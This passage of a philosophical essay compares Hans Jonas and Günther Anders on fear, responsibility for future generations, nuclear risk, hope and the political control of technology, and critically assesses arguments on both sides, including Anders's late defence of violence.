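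The argument is open to objection at almost every step. Biologists can explain the cat's behaviour by inherited programmes shaped by natural selection, without supposing that nature as a whole has a purpose. Theis also finds that Jonas wavered over where in nature purpose begins. In 1979 Jonas allowed that life might have begun by pure chance, but he later wrote that matter had contained latent subjectivity from the start. Theis thinks it makes no sense to speak of purpose in mere matter.

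The larger difficulty is Jonas's move from "is" to "ought". David Hume had argued that no statement of fact implies a duty without some further premise. Jonas's further premise is that having purposes is good in itself, and his support for it is weak. The supposed paradox of wanting an end to all purposes isn't a contradiction. A person could consistently count this wish among the things that should end, just as a club can validly vote to dissolve itself. The paradox doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care whether purposes exist, because that person isn't denying anything.

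Jonas seems to have known this, since he conceded in a footnote that his axiom has something of an *argumentum ad hominem*, an appeal to what his readers already believe. It exploits their spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible answers, so it can't prove that the preference is correct. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, gives Jonas's admission particular attention in discussing how he presented his ethics to the public.

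The example of the newborn is more convincing, and few people would ask for a proof before feeding a hungry baby. But a sceptic can answer that the onlooker already believes that people should help the helpless, and that the baby only prompts the onlooker to act on this belief. Even if the example works, it proves less than Jonas needs. Chacón Aguirre doubts that it extends to every living thing. It also doesn't extend easily to people who don't exist, since Jonas held that a child has no right to exist before it is conceived. The example can support a duty not to ruin the world for the children who will be born, but it can't show that there must always be more children.

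The value of purpose in general also gives no reason to favour human beings, since a planet inhabited only by mice would still be full of purposes. Jonas replied that only humans can take responsibility, so it would end with them. But this is a reason to preserve humanity only for someone who already thinks there ought to be responsible beings.

### Anders's refusal of a proof

Anders didn't try to derive a duty from the nature of things. Rasini quotes him calling himself an "ontological conservative", by which he meant that the first task was to preserve the world, whatever it is like. He did not claim that everything in it was good, and he thought the situation too urgent to spend time studying Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. According to Toya, he saw the campaign against the bomb as a revolt that needed no universally valid principle to support it.

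Liessmann (2003), in *Verzweiflung und Verantwortung* ("Despair and Responsibility"), makes this refusal one of the two main differences between the men. In Toya's summary, Jonas and Anders disagree sharply about whether anyone can justify their shared concern for human survival. Toya accepts this contrast and objects only that Liessmann treats Jonas's and Anders's accounts of the danger as the same.

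The other main difference Liessmann sees between Anders and Jonas concerns God after Auschwitz, and he considers it the sharper of the two. Anders reasoned that a God who allowed Auschwitz could not be good, and concluded that there was no God. Jonas held that God was good but not omnipotent, and so could not have prevented the murders. Anders's argument is effective against the traditional belief in a God who is both good and all-powerful, but not against a God who lacks the power to intervene. But Jonas had to give up much of what believers have hoped for from God, including rescue.

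The two conclusions have nearly the same consequence for humanity's survival, since neither a powerless God nor an absent one will stop a nuclear war. But they differ over what would be lost. In a 1961 essay that Theis cites, Jonas called man the mortal trustee of an immortal cause and wrote that the future of a divine adventure on earth lay in unsteady human hands. Anders saw no such cause beyond humanity itself. Jonas meant his ethics to work without belief in such a cause, but Theis considers its foundation implicitly theological. The belief would certainly make it easier to accept that existence is better than nothing.

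Jonas's position therefore depends on metaphysical claims that many of his readers will reject. They can still adopt his imperative if they already want humanity to continue, but then they don't need his proof. Anders avoids this problem, but Toya observes that moral imagination can help people understand what a weapon would do and can't by itself establish that they ought to prevent it. Anders would have nothing more to teach someone who fully imagined the end of humanity and didn't mind. Such people are probably rare, though, and Jonas's axiom about purposes seems unlikely to move them either.

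Many more people care about those now alive but ask why they should make sacrifices for strangers two centuries away. The bomb hardly raises this question, because it threatens the living, who have their own reasons to want it gone. The question matters more for slow damage, because most of the people who enjoy the benefits will be dead before the worst harm arrives. This helps explain why Jonas, who feared slow damage most, felt such a need for a proof. Anders recognised that present actions might end the future only in "the seventh generation", but he offered no argument that people living now should make sacrifices to prevent it.

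## What should fear achieve, and what action should follow?

Anders and Jonas both thought people should be more afraid than they were. Anders wanted fear to make people's feelings match the scale of what they were doing. Jonas wanted this too, but he also wanted to learn from fear.

### The courage to be afraid

In 1957 Anders told his readers to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warranted. He thought people could train themselves to do this, even though nobody can become afraid on command. Chiarello describes the exercises Anders proposed for stretching the moral imagination, which Anders admitted had something mystical about them. His main example was music. He argued that people who make or enjoy art invent new feelings as well as expressing ones they already have, and that these new feelings require more of the soul than usual.

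Anders also recommended exaggeration. Toya explains that moral imagination, in Anders's sense, means picturing the worst destruction a harmless-looking product could cause, using literature and art as well as data.

Music may show that people can enlarge their feelings, but it doesn't show that they will direct those feelings at the right things. Someone can weep at a requiem and go back to work at a bomb factory the next morning. In theses he wrote in February 1959 for students at the Free University of Berlin, published in Spanish in Anders (2019), *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, Anders conceded that the exercises would often fail but argued that even failure is useful. A person who has tried and failed to imagine the effects of an action has been warned against starting it.

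This argument is better than the one about music because it works even if nobody's imagination grows. It gives people a reason to examine an action more carefully when its effects are too large to imagine. But if they treated it as a prohibition, it would also rule out actions like eradicating smallpox, which has saved many millions of people, more than anyone can picture.

The Berlin theses also describe the right kind of fear. It should be fearless, in that people who feel it don't mind being called cowards. It should drive them into the streets and not under their beds. It should also be loving, with people fearing for the whole world, including later generations, and not only for themselves. Anders condensed this into a parody of the biblical commandment, telling his readers to frighten their neighbours as themselves.

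Mackowitz (2017), in *Die Lethargie der Hoffenden*, objects that Anders blamed hope for making people lethargic while stirring up fears that paralyse them just as much. Anders had defined the fear he called for as non-paralysing, but that doesn't determine how frightened people will behave. Psychologists who study health warnings have generally found that frightening messages work better when they also include steps people can take. Anders offers less of this guidance in his theses. He tells readers to speak up and to frighten others, but says little about how a frightened public could change a government's policy.

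*Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) cites polls from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, and in which some told the researchers that atomic weapons meant death. The fear later receded, but the weapons stayed. This suggests that Anders overrated the lack of fear as a cause and underrated how hard it is to turn fear into policy, since a large public could fear the bomb, at least for a while.

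### What fear can reveal

Jonas agreed with Anders that people have to work at being afraid. In Rasini's account, he thought their first duty was to imagine the distant effects of their actions, and their second was to summon a feeling to match. In his heuristics of fear, he added that people recognise evil far more easily than good, because evil forces itself on them while good can go unnoticed. A healthy person, for example, may not think about health for years. Jonas concluded that people who want to know what they really value should consult their fears before their wishes.

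Toya's main distinction is that Anders thinks imagination helps people grasp the destructive power of what they have made, while Jonas thinks it helps them discover a norm, an idea of the human being that they ought to protect. Toya notes that Jonas valued science fiction for this purpose, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* shows how it can work. Nobody in the novel's society is starving or at war, and drugs keep everyone content. Readers who are still horrified may realise that they care about something besides contentment, such as the freedom to be unhappy for a good reason.

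Toya's distinction is useful but a little too sharp. When Anders asks for a loving fear, he is already telling people whom to care about, and Rasini points out that he wanted to make human beings whole again by reuniting their faculties. That is an idea of what a human being should be. Unlike Jonas, Anders didn't think people needed to discover this idea by being afraid.

Jonas's method has a weakness that Anders's mostly avoids. Fear can reveal a prejudice as easily as a value. Many people once felt horror at interracial marriage, and they learned nothing from that horror about what deserved protection. Jonas treated fear only as the start of an inquiry, so he can reply that people must examine their fears. But they need some other standard to judge those fears by, and for that Jonas relied on his disputed argument that being is better than nothing.

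### The priority of the bad forecast

Forecasts about new technology are uncertain, and experts often disagree. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* Jonas argued that when humanity's survival may be at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. One of his reasons was that technology takes large steps that may leave no time to correct mistakes, unlike the small steps that let evolution survive its own. He also held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, because it doesn't belong to them.

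An example shows how far this departs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of bringing a large gain and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the continued existence of humanity is worth 100 units, the expected loss is 1 unit (0.01 × 100). The project therefore has a positive expected value if the gain is worth more than about 1.01 units (0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 1). Someone who judged by expected value and put the gain at 2 units would approve the project, but Jonas would reject it however large the gain.

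His answer looks wiser when there is more than one project. If a society approved 69 in succession, each with its own 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, the chance that anyone survived would fall just below one half (0.99^69), even though each project might have seemed worth the risk when it was approved.

A defender of expected value could reply that 100 units is too low, and that the extinction of humanity would be infinitely bad. The test would then give the same result as Jonas's rule for the project, but it would be useless elsewhere, because almost any policy has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, and so every option would have an infinite expected loss. Jonas's rule has a similar problem unless it ignores very small risks. He gave no figure for how likely a disaster must be before it counts, and without one, opponents could block almost any research by inventing a sufficiently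 frightening story.

Nuclear deterrence is harder still, because every option is dangerous. A state that keeps its weapons may use them through error or escalation. Giving them up may invite blackmail, and a later crisis could set off a race to rearm. If nobody may gamble with humanity's survival, both choices seem forbidden. Jonas did allow people to take great risks to avert a supreme evil, though not merely to improve their lives. But supporters and opponents of deterrence can both say they are averting such an evil.

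One way to break the tie is to ask which evil people could recover from. Jaspers and others had argued that only the threat of total destruction kept totalitarianism in check. In the Berlin theses, Anders answered that this reasoning dated from the days when only one side had the bomb, and had since become suicidal. He called the threat totalitarian because it turned the earth into a concentration camp with no way out. He also pointed out that political conditions change, whereas a nuclear war would end all such change. This last reply is the most useful here because it gives a reason to consider extinction worse than tyranny. The dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991 supports his point that political conditions change, though defenders of deterrence would say it helped bring that about.

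Even then, applying the rule requires estimates of the risks. If keeping the weapons carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century and giving them up carried half that, Jonas's rule would favour giving them up. If the figures were reversed, it would favour keeping them. Nobody knows the real figures, so the rule can't settle the choice between a small arsenal and none. It does settle some easier questions, such as whether a government may build more warheads for prestige or bargaining power. It may not, because Jonas prohibited risking everyone's survival for the sake of a gain.

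### Does hope help or harm?

Rasini thinks Jonas and Anders differ most deeply over the future. Jonas thought the future was in danger but still possible, and wanted an ethics that would keep it possible. In Rasini's reading, Anders thought the bomb had already destroyed the future. On this view, people can choose only whether to understand that they have no future, and the best they can do is prolong the present. Hope is then harmful because it leads people to wait for rescue, which Anders considered immoral.

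Mackowitz traces this suspicion of hope to unpublished papers in which Anders criticised the belief in progress. Anders wrote that people in a competitive economy use this belief to reassure themselves that its disorder will somehow turn out well. He saw hope as the belief's chief virtue and compared it to a poisoned gift that the gods gave humans to keep them from using the freedom they had received from Prometheus.

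This criticism is fair when applied to people who hope that somebody else will solve the problem, but not to a patient who takes an unpleasant medicine because she hopes to recover. Anders seems to have known the difference in 1957. His commandments of that year reject only unearned hope, so they are less hopeless than Rasini's reading suggests. In them he describes giving up hope as what people do when they fold their hands and resign themselves to the gap between their faculties, and he says that people will be "entitled to hope" for survival once they have learned to judge their instruments as strictly as themselves.

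Rasini's claim that Anders left humanity no future also needs qualifying. In a passage she quotes from his 1956 volume, Anders refers only to the *possible* absence of a future. And if people can prolong the present indefinitely, their great-grandchildren will be born and grow old in it, which is most of what people mean by a future. Anders did rule out a return to the age before the bomb.

Jonas would have agreed that nobody should sit and wait. He called fatalism a mortal sin. In a chapter of Spinelli (2026), *Intorno a Hans Jonas*, Luca Settimo connects this phrase with lectures Jonas gave in New York in 1970 about the ancient Stoics, who held that everything happens by necessity and that a wise person is free because he inwardly agrees to it. Jonas called this a "trick" that abolishes tragedy by declaring that whatever happens is good. He thought real freedom required the ability to change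 the course of events.

Anders isn't a fatalist in this sense, since he told people to do everything they could to postpone the end. But his outlook and Jonas's are still likely to lead readers to take on different kinds of work. People who expect only to put off a disaster have good reason to stay alert, which is a suitable response to the nuclear threat. Dealing with the slow damage that worried Jonas requires decades-long projects, such as replacing power stations or restoring forests, and people will find it hard to start these unless they believe things can get better.

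Jonas said he placed a paradoxical hope in the power of catastrophes to educate people where reason had failed. This fits awkwardly with his heuristics of fear, which was supposed to let people learn from disasters they had only imagined. It also assumes that the catastrophe will be small enough for people to survive and learn from it.

### From letters to self-defence

Anders looked for a person whose case would show others the new moral situation, and thought he had found one in Claude Eatherly. According to *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen* (Bauer, 2018), Anders's partner came across a *Newsweek* article about Eatherly, the former major who had given the go-ahead for the Hiroshima attack. He was now in a military psychiatric hospital in Waco, Texas, after a suicide attempt and several crimes. Anders wrote to him on 3 June 1959, and Eatherly's reply was dated nine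 days later. Anders told him that technology had made it possible to become "guiltlessly guilty". A person can be fitted into an operation like a screw into a machine, without seeing what the operation will do. Anders thought this could happen to anyone, so he saw everyone as a potential Claude.

The letters came out as a book in 1961 and brought Anders more public attention than anything else he did as a campaigner. But in 1964 the American writer William Bradford Huie published *The Hiroshima Pilot*, which cast considerable doubt on Eatherly's story. The idea of guiltless guilt doesn't depend on Eatherly, since it follows from Anders's account of modern work. But if Eatherly's breakdown had other causes, his case doesn't show that a person's conscience can eventually respond to a deed on that scale. Costello describes how Anders tried to present Eatherly as a moral example who could unite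 a movement. This strategy risked leading people who doubted Eatherly to doubt the cause as well.

By 1986 Anders had lost patience with persuasion. In a message to a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, available in English as Anders (2014), *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, he cheerfully accepted the charge that he was sowing panic and called it his profession. He also attacked peaceful nuclear power, and saw no difference between dying from a missile and dying from a reactor: "Dead means dead." He considered supporters of nuclear power worse than President Truman because they knew more about the danger than Truman had.

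That is true for the person who dies, but the number of deaths matters too. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but no reactor accident could kill as many people as a nuclear war. Coal smoke has also killed far more people than nuclear power stations have. Anders had asked in 1957 for fear in proportion to the danger. By that standard, someone who fears a reactor as much as a nuclear arsenal is mistaken, and needs statistics as well as imagination to correct the mistake.

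In the same theses, Anders mocked protesters who offer flowers, go on hunger strike or form human chains. He thought such gestures mainly gave the protesters a good conscience. He wanted people to obstruct those who could order mass destruction and to curtail their power. He cited the resistance at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where opponents were trying to stop construction of a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant.

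Anders soon went further and defended violence in an imaginary interview whose title means "State of Emergency and Emergency Self-Defence", arguing that humanity was under threat and had a right to defend itself. The interview caused controversy, and a volume of widely differing responses appeared in 1987. Chiarello sees despair in this turn. Anders had come to believe that technology was undemocratic by nature and that democratic politics could not counter it, so he concluded that only another undemocratic force could.

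The appeal to self-defence is weak. The ordinary right applies when an identifiable attacker poses an immediate threat that force can stop. By Anders's own account, the nuclear danger was permanent and countless people contributed to it. If he was right, violence against individuals could not end the danger, and the appeal to self-defence would justify such violence indefinitely. He had made a similar point in a 1935 story, *Der Hungermarsch*, which Mackowitz discusses. Starving farm workers march on a provincial capital and kill the mayor, but this is only revenge on one man, and a hundred others are waiting to take his place.

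### Who should apply the brakes?

Jonas put his trust in restraint, foresight and public institutions. He wanted a science of long-range forecasting to inform the moral imagination. He thought technology had begun to control the people who made it, and he wanted societies to gain control over it. Chernilo observes that Jonas regarded these political questions as applied ethics, secondary to his work on the foundations of ethics. This may help explain why his most disputed remarks are about politics.

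In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas considered which kind of government could best impose sacrifices for the sake of the future. He thought a communist dictatorship had one advantage over liberal democracy, the ability to carry out necessary measures that most people would vote against. Chiarello reads this as sympathy for a well-meaning autocracy and calls its rulers a new version of Plato's philosopher-kings. He cites Virginie Schoefs, who sees the move from ethics to politics as the weakest part of Jonas's system, and Gérard Lebrun, who asks what would entitle a committee of ethicists to censor research outside its competence.

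Jonas was less confident than this criticism implies. He asked how an elite fit for the task could arise and what powers it should have, and he didn't claim to know. Saying that dictators can impose unpopular measures isn't the same as recommending dictatorship. But his comparison leaves out the important fact that a government able to force sacrifices on its citizens can also force them to accept pollution, and can punish anyone who reports it. Foresight depends on people who are free to deliver bad news, and dictatorships tend to silence them. The Soviet authorities drained much of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and in 1986 they waited about a day and a half before evacuating the town next to the burning reactor at Chernobyl.

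### Changing how research is done

Chiarello's main objection to both men is that they were so intent on slowing technology down that they neglected the possibility of doing research differently. Scientists, citizens and the people a new product might harm could decide together what to develop, aiming at justice and a healthy environment instead of profit. He also finds Jonas inconsistent for wanting to restrain the application of discoveries while leaving science free to make them. Jonas himself had shown that modern science and technology depend on each other at every step, so it is hard to see how a society could hold back one without the other.

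The objection is strongest on energy. Jonas considered a technology that served social needs better, and granted that much of the world's poverty had economic and political causes. But he thought this wouldn't be enough, because growing production would still run into the limits of food, raw materials and energy, and finally of the heat the planet could bear. He expected sun and wind to supply only a very small part of the energy people needed. Chiarello replies that later developments seem to have refuted this. Solar and wind power produced about 15 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and their share was rising quickly. Jonas's rule about bad forecasts would have allowed people to invent better solar panels without prompting them to do so.

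Anders seems more open to criticism, since he wrote that technology naturally favours rule by the few. But he partly answers it in his Chernobyl theses. When someone called him a machine-breaker, he replied that he objected to missiles because they existed, and to nuclear electricity because of how it was produced. His objection to nuclear electricity does not rule out producing electricity in other ways.

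Anders's refusal is reasonable in the case of missiles. During the 1950s, weapons designers worked on so-called clean hydrogen bombs, which would spread less fallout. Anders remarked that they were trying to improve their product by making it less effective, and that any state using such bombs would keep the dirty ones in reserve. A weapon for destroying cities would be unacceptable no matter who directed the research. Chiarello's proposal works for useful technologies that cause harm as a side effect, which include most of the ones that worried Jonas.

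Public debate about research doesn't remove Jonas's difficulty with democracy, however, because it gives a voice to the people who attend, and the unborn can't. Chiarello suggests that representatives could speak for animals and other living things that can't speak for themselves. A society could also appoint representatives for future generations. Wales has had a commissioner for this purpose since 2016. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them, so voters and their governments still have to choose to listen.
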